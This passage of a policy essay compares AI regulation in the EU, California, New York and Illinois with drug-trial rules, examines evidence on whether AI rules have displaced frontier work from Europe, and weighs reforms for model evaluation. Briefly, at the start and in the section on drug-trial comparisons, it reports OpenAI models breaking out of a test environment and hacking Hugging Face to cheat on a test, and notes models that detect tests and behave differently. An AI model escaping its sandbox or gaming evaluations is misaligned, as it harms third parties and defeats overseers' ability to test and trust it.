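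This gap matters because a model can do harm before anyone buys it. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. One was OpenAI's flagship model, Sol. A laboratory that tested an unreleased model in this way could argue that the research exemption covered the test, even if the model attacked a company in Europe.

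### Enforcement since August 2026

Most of the duties on AI model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or issue fines until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and run its own tests on a model, through the model's software interface or with access to its source code. It can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's articles on evaluation do not mention unreleased models, so a provider might again cite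 the research exemption.

On 24 August the AI Office made its first formal requests for information, which went to companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, found the office very cooperative before August. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

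Stan puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. Few companies can afford to train models of this kind, so a unit that size may be able to examine each company's evaluations from time to time, but it probably can't repeat the important tests for every release.

The AI Office does have an advantage over drug regulators. The FDA could not rerun the sintilimab trial, but evaluators in Brussels can test a model that runs in Virginia and repeat a company's tests to check the results. They still have to rely largely on the company's documents and answers to find out whether the laboratory guards its hardware properly or how its staff use an unreleased model. The Act's articles on supervising models do not mention laboratory visits.

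### Whom California and New York bind

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model.

A company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost a large company up to $1 million.

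Large companies must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore addresses unreleased models more directly than the AI Act does. Its duties begin when a model is trained rather than when it is sold, but its text does not limit them to models trained in California. A company that trains in Texas and sells to Californians probably has to comply, although the state would struggle to enforce the law against a developer with no connection to California.

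New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so either developing a model there or offering it there is enough. A company that moves its researchers to New Jersey will still have to comply if New Yorkers use its model.

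Neither state requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model.

### A laboratory moves from Paris to San Francisco

Suppose a Paris laboratory has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory earns €1 billion a year, including €300 million from customers in the EU. It then moves its headquarters, staff and computers to San Francisco but keeps selling the model in the EU.

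| Rule | Position after the move |
|---|---|
| Documentation, information for customers, copyright policy and training summary | Keeps |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Keeps |
| Notice to the Commission, information requests, model access and fines | Keeps |
| Representative in the EU | Gains this duty |
| Possible EU duties for a model used only inside the laboratory | Probably escapes, unless the use supports a service in the EU or affects people's rights there |
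| EU rules for employers that use AI, for example to screen job applicants | Largely escapes for staff outside the EU |
| EU copyright law on the copying involved in training | Probably escapes for new copying in California, but still needs a copyright policy |
| California's SB 53 | Probably applied already if it had customers there, and now clearly applies |

The table's exception for internal use comes from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which mentions models used in processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

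A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical file exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It must resign and inform the office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the law. The laboratory therefore gains a new duty by leaving Paris.

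The copyright duty is another market-access rule. The Act's preamble says that a provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model. If a French newspaper has properly reserved its rights against automated copying, the laboratory's policy should respect that reservation, even though American law might permit the copying in California.

Moving its research abroad would save the laboratory very little of the cost of complying with the AI Act. Suppose compliance costs €10 million a year and European sales bring in €100 million in profit. Leaving the European market would avoid nearly all of the compliance cost but lose the €100 million, so the laboratory would rather stay and comply. A possible fine of up to €30 million gives it another reason to comply. If its European profit were only €5 million, it might well withdraw. A market-access rule can therefore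 keep products out of Europe even when it gives companies little reason to move research.

Some companies based outside the EU already pay attention to the Act. Hajdari describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide, in which 47% of those that cited the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That is only about 100 companies, because few cited the Act. Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but many may have one because they sell or use AI in the EU. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that the Act applies to foreign companies than that they follow it voluntarily.

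### If Europe licensed training or internal use

The result would be very different if the EU licensed training the way it authorises trials. Suppose the laboratory needed a licence to use computers in the EU for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and the licence cost €10 million a year in staff time and delay. The laboratory could avoid the licence by renting computers in Virginia, and its researchers could stay in Paris. Moving a trial is much harder because it needs doctors and patients in the new location.

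The EU could tie a licence to other parts of the work, but the laboratory could still avoid it.

| What would need a licence | How the laboratory could avoid it | What it could still do in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training on computers in the EU | Rent computers abroad | Keep its researchers in Paris and sell the model |
| Training by a company based in the EU | Move the company that develops the model | Rent European computers and sell the model |
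| Internal use by staff in the EU | Move the staff who use the unreleased model | Sell the model after release |

In each case, the laboratory would keep its existing duties under the AI Act for any model it sold in Europe, but it would escape the licence and any extra safeguards the licence imposed. The licence would work best on organisations that can't easily move, such as a public university with its own computers. Academic sponsors were in a similar position under the Directive.

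Moving research abroad could also protect Europeans less in AI than in medicine. If the TGN1412 trial had moved from London to Melbourne, British volunteers would have escaped injury and Australians would have faced the danger instead. If a laboratory moves a dangerous test from Paris to San Francisco, the model may still be able to attack a European company over the internet. The EU would have lost the research and some of its power to supervise it, while still facing some of the risk.

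Still, rules that depend on location have an advantage. Local authorities can enter a data centre, question staff or order a company to switch off its computers, even if the company never intends to sell the model. Market-access rules have least force in that case. California can demand information about internal use from the laboratories located there. Because many of the leading laboratories and their staff are already in the United States, a national licence would also be harder to avoid there than in Europe.

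The EU could try to cover training abroad by making safe training a condition of sale, just as it requires foreign drug trials to meet equivalent standards. A laboratory that moved to San Francisco would still have to meet that condition. But the AI Office would have to check how a company trained its model on another continent, possibly months earlier, and would face many of the same difficulties as the FDA's inspectors. The condition also would not apply to a laboratory's most dangerous model if the laboratory used it internally and never sold it in Europe.

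## Have AI rules moved frontier work out of Europe so far?

A laboratory that leaves Europe but keeps selling there must still meet most of its duties under the AI Act. If the Act displaces anything, the first sign should therefore be models that reach Europe late or never. Research and companies might leave later, if at all.

### Models that came late or never

The best evidence on releases is the GovAI study of 375 language models from four American companies, which covers June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41 models) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI analysed 68 cases in all, so it apparently counted a model twice if it was affected in both places.

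Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Another nine seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

Public explanations can be misleading, because a company short of chips may find it convenient to blame regulators. Meta had the highest rate of delays, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK, and it has openly criticised EU rules. But even if regulation was not the main cause in a quarter of the 56 cases, it would still be the main cause in 42 of the 68.

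The main obstacle was data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data. Models trained on public posts or photographs learn from personal data, and companies were unsure what European regulators would accept. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release such a model in the EU, and GPS Daily's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over unpredictable regulation* reports that the problem was complying with the GDPR. The following year Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

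GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any release, but the Act's duties for model providers applied during only the last ten of the 96 months GovAI studied. GovAI published the study in June 2026, before the Commission could enforce those duties, so it can't show how companies respond to the threat of a fine. In an earlier review of late launches, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) names the AI Act as the law cited in OpenAI's case, the GDPR in Meta's and the EU's competition rules for large platforms in Apple's.

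Britain is a useful comparison because it has no AI Act but kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. Companies still delayed or withheld 7% of releases there. GovAI attributes the higher EU figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Trial sponsors likewise faced different delays in different countries under the same Directive.

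Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies released a model to the American public while holding it back from the EU or the UK. At their average pace over the whole period, they would have released about 20 models in those months. If each model had an 11% chance of being delayed, the chance of seeing no delays would be 10%. With 40 releases, it would be 1%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

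GovAI suggests that companies now have more experienced compliance teams and that regulators have made the rules clearer. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to avoid delay. According to a commentary posted by Willison (2026), they recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering changes to make the data rules more workable for AI. If GovAI is right about the causes of the delays, those changes could affect release dates more than this year's amendments to the AI Act.

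### American controls and the first months of enforcement

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to two leading Anthropic models because of US export controls. Fable had been widely available, while Mythos had been limited to selected organisations. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals, so it shut off all access, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). In the same month, OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. A count of models unavailable in Europe would therefore overstate the effect of European rules if it included those withheld because of American ones.

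Within six weeks of gaining its enforcement powers in August, the Commission was publicly discussing the strongest of them, recalling models. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could even do this in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat could make companies more cautious about releasing models in Europe, but it could also make them test their models more carefully.

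The evidence for one possible delay since then is weak. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, complains that OpenAI launched its new model on 3 September without an option to keep customers' data in the EU, and concludes that the model did not reach Europe at all. But the missing option mainly affects customers that have to store data in Europe, and does not show that OpenAI withheld the model from everyone else. OpenAI also gave business and security partners access first, so most of its paying subscribers had to wait.

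Some companies seem to have released models without finishing the required documents. In early August, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 of the public summaries of training content that the Act requires and counted about 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If companies released the models that lack summaries in the EU anyway, this requirement did not keep those models out.

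That could change if the Commission starts imposing fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October critics were complaining about the slow pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. A smooth release under light enforcement is weak evidence of how companies would behave under strict enforcement.

### Can patents show whether research has moved?

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), uses patents to measure research. Its database holds 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of them on core AI techniques. The paper compares patenting before and after the GDPR, the Green Deal climate rules, and the AI Act.

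For the AI Act, the paper compares average yearly AI patent applications in 2016–2020 with those in 2021, when the Commission proposed the law. Applications grew by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. It concludes that the EU outperformed the United States and that the rules did not suppress innovation.

The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. AI patenting was growing fast everywhere, so almost any later year would show a large increase over an average centred on 2018. The EU's 98% increase is equivalent to roughly 26% growth a year over three years, and the American figure to about 21%. EU patenting may have been growing faster than American patenting well before the Commission proposed anything.

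To allow for earlier trends, Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of countries whose AI patenting had followed a path similar to the EU's before 2021. Half of the mix was the United States, and the rest was Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. In 2021, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one. They then repeated the exercise for each of 11 other countries as if it had passed the law. The EU's result ranked only seventh of the 12, so a gap of that size could easily arise without the law. They acknowledge that they can't make stronger claims with only one year of later data.

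More patent data would not soon show whether AI rules have moved frontier work out of Europe. Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties on model providers, which were not in the 2021 proposal, applied only from August 2025. Patent offices normally keep an application secret for 18 months after the first filing, so a database released in February 2026 is complete only up to about August 2024, a year before the duties began.

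Patents are also a poor measure of frontier work. Only a few companies train the most capable models, while thousands file AI patents, so if a leading laboratory that filed 20 applications a year left Paris, the European total would barely change. Laboratories can keep their most valuable training methods secret instead of patenting them.

Tomić and Dragičević use the same data to test whether Europe is losing its AI researchers. In 2022 European organisations applied for about 98 AI patents on work by inventors living in the United States, while American organisations applied for about 77 on work by inventors living in the EU. They read this as evidence against a brain drain. However, the data classify inventors by where they live when they file, so a researcher who trained in Munich and moved to California counts as an American inventor. The test therefore misses researchers who left Europe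 before filing.

The paper's GDPR results are relevant here because GovAI blames that law for most release delays and the EU did not combine it with large subsidies. After 2018, European patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 23%, compared with 47% for American ones. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European growth was 71% and American growth 44%. Tomić and Dragičević treat these patents as higher in quality. But a team from France, Germany and the Netherlands counts as three countries, while one from California, Texas and New York counts as one, so the faster European growth may partly reflect more cooperation within Europe. The patents also do not measure AI training, where the GDPR has caused most of the difficulty.

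### The estimate that regulation explains 2%

Tomić and Dragičević report that the gap in research intensity (spending on research and development as a share of the economy) between the EU and the United States grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. They compared 33 countries over those 19 years to estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains.

| Factor | Share of the gap explained | 95% confidence interval |
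|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 43% to 59% |
| Mix of industries | 48% | 40% to 57% |
| Public research spending | 34% | 26% to 42% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% | 6% to 18% |
| Market integration | 8% | 2% to 14% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4.0% to 9.7% |

The shares add up to about 155%. The authors attribute this to overlap between the factors, so the shares can't all be separate contributions. Public research spending is also part of the total the model is meant to explain, so some of its 34% share follows by definition.

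The regulation figure is based on an index from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that measures how far national rules restrict competition in product markets. The index does not cover AI rules, and the AI Act did not exist during the period. Some of the other factors also depend on law. Europe's capital markets, for example, are fragmented partly because each country has its own rules on tax, insolvency and securities. A critic of European regulation would count much of that 51% as support for their view.

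The estimate weakens the argument that strict product rules are the main reason Europe spends less on research, but it cannot rule out an effect of the AI Act on a few frontier laboratories.

### What leaves when a company leaves

*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that 3.3–4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital move abroad, compared with 0.3–0.5% of comparable start-ups without it. Of the venture-backed companies that move, 97% keep some operations in their home country.

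The study covered almost 17,000 venture-backed companies, according to Science|Business, so roughly 560–730 moved, and only about 20 of those left completely. The share that moved ranges from 14.9% in Romania to 1.9% in Italy and Spain, and an EU-wide law cannot easily explain an eightfold difference between member states.

Europe could keep most of its start-ups and still lose much of the growth, so the 97% figure can sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose a start-up with 20 engineers in Lyon moves its headquarters to Boston and hires 80 people there. It has kept all its French jobs and counts as a partial move, but four-fifths of its staff are now in America. Weik et al. studied start-ups in 17 countries and found that most of a relocating company's workforce ends up abroad. About 6% of the start-ups in their data moved, but they accounted for 17% of the total value created.

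The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) gives the clearest account of the companies' motives. It uses answers from 71 of the 440 companies contacted, of which 55 had moved to the United States and 13 to Britain. The founders and executives mainly wanted larger markets and more funding. The most important immediate trigger was American investors' preference for companies based in the United States. Investors had explicitly asked 11 of the companies to move.

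All 71 companies had moved only partly. They typically set up an American parent company and hired sales staff there, while keeping research and engineering in the EU. Some of the American entities were little more than shells for the benefit of investors and customers. If strict rules on research were driving these companies out, one would expect them to move their laboratories abroad and keep their sales staff in Europe.

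The AI Act could have caused few of these departures, because the bank's original list covered moves between 2010 and 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. The Act may still have added to the founders' frustration with regulation. Many thought it slowed experiments at a stage when speed matters, and they also criticised the GDPR, tax paperwork, labour law and the need to have company documents notarised.

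The interview sample was also not representative, and it left out companies that had stayed in Europe. If those companies complained just as much about the AI Act, the complaints would not explain why others left.

### Erixon's count of departures

The economist Fredrik Erixon makes a much more dramatic claim. In his commentary *Europe's AI overregulation* (2026), he reports keeping a tally of European AI companies that had left because of the AI Act, which reached 74 in March 2026. A member of a German technology industry audience then surveyed a network of start-ups and sent him 136 examples from the previous 18 months. Erixon says these companies had moved completely, including their development work.

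Erixon publishes neither list and does not explain how the AI Act was identified as the reason in either count. Without the names, nobody can check whether a company closed its European office, or whether it was also following an American investor. The 136 is also several times the number of complete departures that the Joint Research Centre's figures imply among almost 17,000 companies. That study covered only venture-backed companies and may have missed the most recent moves, but the difference is large enough to need explaining.

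Erixon's best example is Siemens, whose chief executive, Roland Busch, said that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of European regulation. Busch can decide where the money goes, so his public statement is evidence of displacement. But Siemens has an interest in lighter rules, and its plan may change. More importantly, Siemens is concerned with AI in factories and machinery, which raises different legal questions from training a frontier model.

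### How AI rules could still displace work

The rules may be having an effect even though few cases have been proven. Companies can respond to a law before it applies, as German trial sponsors did in 2004 when they rushed to file under the old rules. Uncertainty about the rules may be enough to make companies leave. EU negotiators agreed only on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to begin that August, according to AI Central, a newsletter. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that raised money in 2025 had to plan for the earlier date, without the technical standards that were supposed to explain how to comply.

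Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If lawyers, documentation and testing cost a company €300,000 a year, they use 15% of a €2 million budget but only 0.03% of a €1 billion budget. Academic sponsors of drug trials faced the same problem with insurance and monitoring.

American investors can magnify a small legal difference. An investor who knows American law may ask a start-up to move just to avoid learning another legal system, even without evidence that the AI Act is expensive. Weik et al. estimate that one in ten American investments leads to a relocation, with a stronger effect where local finance is poor. Some founders may also set up in the United States from the beginning, and relocation counts would miss their companies, just as trial registries miss studies that a hospital never starts.

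These arguments are strongest for start-ups that build products with AI. The Act's heaviest model duties apply only to companies that can afford enormous training runs, and the paperwork is a small expense for them. The rules could still reduce frontier work in Europe indirectly, if a start-up that would have become a leading laboratory left while it was small. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

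### Capital, computing power, customers and pay

The rival explanation is that Europe lacks several things a frontier laboratory needs, though not trained people. Kiorri's *The AI brain drain* cites an estimate that Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States. But the United States has more of the leading laboratories and the largest computing clusters, so researchers who want to work on the biggest models often go there. European start-ups also find it harder to raise the large later investment rounds that pay for growth.

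If a European laboratory needed €2 billion a year for computing and staff and spent €10 million on complying with the AI Act, abolishing the Act would save it 0.5% of its budget. An investor who provided the rest would help it much more.

Customers also draw companies to the United States. The founders interviewed for the European Investment Bank said that American businesses were quicker to buy new technology and that one large market was easier to serve than 27 national ones. The second advantage is partly legal, because European countries still have different tax, labour and company rules. But those differences predate the AI Act and affect companies outside AI too.

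Kiorri reports that AI salaries in the United States are typically 30–70% higher than in most of Europe. This gap gives engineers a good reason to leave Europe, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their engineers there. It helps to explain why start-ups move their headquarters to America but leave their technical teams in Europe, even as individual researchers move abroad.

Switzerland and Britain offer a rough check because neither has adopted the AI Act. Kiorri reports that Switzerland attracts AI professionals from nearby countries but loses others to the United States and Britain, so staying outside the EU's rules does not prevent an outflow. Britain was the second most common destination in the bank's interviews, but its appeal is harder to interpret because it has both lighter AI rules and one of Europe's main centres of venture capital.

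The timing supports the rival account more clearly. The European Investment Bank cites figures showing that nearly 30% of European start-ups valued at over $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. The AI Act cannot have caused an outflow that began more than a decade before the Commission proposed it in April 2021, though other European laws may have encouraged some of those companies to leave.

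## Which trial reforms would suit the evaluation of AI models?

There is little sign so far that AI rules have pushed frontier research out of Europe, so governments still have time to design a review of AI models that avoids the Directive's mistakes. Drug regulators have tried six reforms that might also suit AI: one file that several authorities accept, a lead reviewer, duties scaled to risk, a core file with reports on changes, review by accredited outsiders, and deadlines after which an application is approved if the regulator hasn't responded. How well each would work depends on who evaluates the models and how closely a model resembles a drug.

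### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

Developers do most of the testing themselves and usually publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Many also hire private evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, for part of the work.

Governments also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for capabilities and risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

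Under an executive order issued in June, the director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the order calls this arrangement voluntary and disclaims any power to license models.

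Outside auditors will soon join them. In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with President Trump. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, each has until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but the accord has no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

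| Evaluator | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests its own models | Yes, but it earns nothing from a model it holds back |
| Private evaluators | Run the tests a developer hires them for | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models that developers share | No |
| CAISI and the NSA | Test models under voluntary arrangements | Not formally |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and run its own tests | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
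| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Check whether a large developer follows the state's safety rules | No |

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

Most of the risk in a drug trial falls on volunteers who have agreed to take it. An AI model can harm people who never agreed to any risk and cannot withdraw, such as hospital patients if a criminal uses the model to break into the hospital's computers. Ethics committees spend much of their time on consent forms and participants' welfare, so they have no close counterpart in model evaluation, where reviewers have to protect outsiders instead.

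Unlike a drug in storage, an AI model can also be dangerous before its release, because it can already write and run code in the laboratory and a thief can copy it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a review just before release would have come too late to prevent this.

Tests of AI models are much less mature than toxicology. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that scientists can test a single drug compound with a known formula, whereas a frontier model consists of billions of numerical parameters. When testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, they may have asked in the wrong way. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

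There are also very few frontier developers, which makes supervision easier because a regulator can get to know each one. Hardly any are universities or hospitals like those the Directive hurt most. But having so few developers leaves regulators with little experience to draw on. The FDA can estimate how many drugs will fail in phase 2 because thousands have gone through it, while nobody has a comparable failure rate for frontier models.

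### One file for several authorities

Large developers will soon have to give similar documents to several governments. The Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The three state laws and the EU's Code of Practice all call for a safety framework and a report on each new model. A developer could put nearly all of this in one file and add a short annex for local requirements, such as the copyright policy that the EU code calls for.

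Some lawmakers have started to let AI developers avoid duplicate paperwork. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a developer include the required information in its system card instead of writing a separate report. The state can also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules, if that standard is at least as strict on incident reports and audits. California and New York have a similar provision, but only for incident reports.

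Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for some severe harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents. Under the version a senator introduced in February, a developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety rules. Accepting European rules as a substitute could work without the liability shield, which is a questionable bargain.

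A shared file suits AI better than it suits drug trials, because users in Chicago and Paris can have the same model, while two hospitals differ in their staff and equipment. But the saving in paperwork would be modest. If ten developers each filed five times a year with six authorities, they would make 300 filings, compared with nearly 10,000 national applications for drug trials in 2010. The greater benefit is that every authority would see the same evidence and could tell when another had interpreted it differently.

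Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing a complete file. The file would describe how testers got around the model's safeguards and how the company protects the model from theft, so each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak. The NSA's test results are classified, and a developer might not be allowed to show them to EU officials. Companies could share most of the file and let reviewers read the sensitive part on company premises. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site.

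### A lead reviewer

Each kind of danger from AI could have its own equivalent of the reporting member state. The British institute could lead on hacking, CAISI on biological weapons and the AI Office on manipulation, with each sharing its results. Skilled evaluators are scarce and secure access to an unreleased model takes time to arrange, so having all three repeat every test would be wasteful.

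The difficulty is getting governments to trust one another. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In October the Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed its position.

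The reversal may not last, because the American rules are still secret. The administration finalised its framework for testing models in August, but CBS News reported in September that the text had not been released (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British or European regulator would be unwise to give up its own tests and rely on American results that Washington might withhold.

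As in drug trials, a single reviewer is also more likely to miss something, especially while the tests are poor. A second institute adds little if it only reads the first one's report, and much more if it runs its own tests with different methods. For a new model, a lead reviewer should therefore coordinate the other institutes' tests without replacing them. Relying on one institute makes more sense for a minor update.

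### Duties scaled to risk

Lighter monitoring worked reasonably well in ordinary academic trials, partly because doctors already knew many of the treatments. AI laws also scale their duties, but mostly by computing power and revenue. In Illinois, a frontier-model developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue has to publish a basic report on the model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework or an audit.

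Those thresholds are easy to check and spare small companies some expense, but they are poor measures of danger. A company with no revenue could train a model that helps people make weapons, and better training methods could give a model below the computing threshold the same ability. It would be better to base the heavier duties on what a model can do. Every large model could take a short set of standard tests, and models that score high in hacking or biology would go on to a full review.

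The NSA's tests follow this principle for hacking. But Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the classified threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed tests secret but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, and update it over time. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review without learning how to train a model to pass the tests.

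Scaling by capability also has a weakness, because a new model has no track record. Reviewers can justify treating a low-risk drug trial lightly because the medicine has a long record in patients. A new model's low-risk label would depend on immature tests that might have missed the danger. The lighter category should therefore begin with models already in wide use, for uses that have caused little trouble, and expand to new models only as the tests improve.

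### A core file with reports on changes

A developer could keep a core file on a base model, like the one the Biotech Act would allow for a drug. The file would cover the model's training, main test results and security. Each update would then need only a report on what had changed and which tests the developer had repeated.

Of the six repairs, this one addresses the biggest practical difference between models and drugs. Lowagliflozin has the same chemical formula at the end of phase 3 as at the start of phase 1, while a developer may change a model several times a year. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, an early draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, longer than an entire product cycle. The final order allows 30 days.

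### Illustration: a 60-day model and a 75-day review

Suppose a developer updates its model every 60 days and each review takes 75 days, about the limit that the Biotech Act would set for a multinational drug trial. If the developer releases each version on the day it submits it for review, the next version will replace it 15 days before the reviewers finish.

Making the developer wait for approval doesn't solve this. The first version would reach users on day 75, when a newer and perhaps safer one had been ready for 15 days. If the regulator had only one team, a queue would also build up. The developer would submit the seventh version on day 360 and the team would finish reviewing it on day 525, so the wait would have grown from 75 days to 165.

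Shorter reviews of updates make a large difference. The table assumes that the developer releases each version when submitting it for review and that the regulator has enough teams to avoid a queue.

| Length of review | Share of a version's 60 days with a finished review |
|---|---|
| 75 days | 0% |
| 45 days | 25% |
| 30 days | 50% |
| 15 days | 75% |

A full review of the base model could still take 75 days if reports on changes took 15 days. A late verdict also has some value, because a fault in the first version often remains in the second. But a developer could always reply that it had fixed the problem, and the reviewers would have to start again to check.

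### Which changes count?

Under the Directive, countries disagreed about which changes to a trial were substantial. Illinois leaves the similar decision about AI models to developers. Its law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. The rule is flexible, but two companies could treat the same change differently, and both would have a commercial reason to call it minor.

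The size of a change to a model is also a poor guide to its effect. A little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. Connecting an unchanged model to the internet, or letting it work on a task for hours instead of minutes, can make it far more dangerous. A change report would have to cover how the model is used as well as the model itself.

A regulator could base the rule on test results instead. The developer would run the same automated tests on every version and file a report when a score moved by more than an agreed amount, or when the developer gave the model new tools or permissions. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute that draws on interviews with 20 experts, suggests that when developers first assess a model's risks, they also describe the changes they expect to make. Reviewers could then agree in advance which of those changes need a new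 review.

### Review by accredited outsiders

The Illinois audit is the first of its kind in American state law. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to staff with expertise in frontier model safety and may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

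The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the rules, explains any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to WSGR Data Advisor, violations of the law can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

Most of the audit concerns compliance. The law lets each developer write its own framework and set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, within broad headings. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak framework, much as inspectors found after the London accident that the contract company had followed the approved protocol for TGN1412. The audit is useful for detecting when a company departs from its framework, but it won't necessarily show that a model is dangerous.

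The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law reduces the conflict of interest by barring either company from having a financial interest in the other and by forbidding payments that depend on the result. But if the people who carry out the audit have conflicts of their own, the law requires only that the report disclose them. Many people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked for a developer and may still own shares in it.

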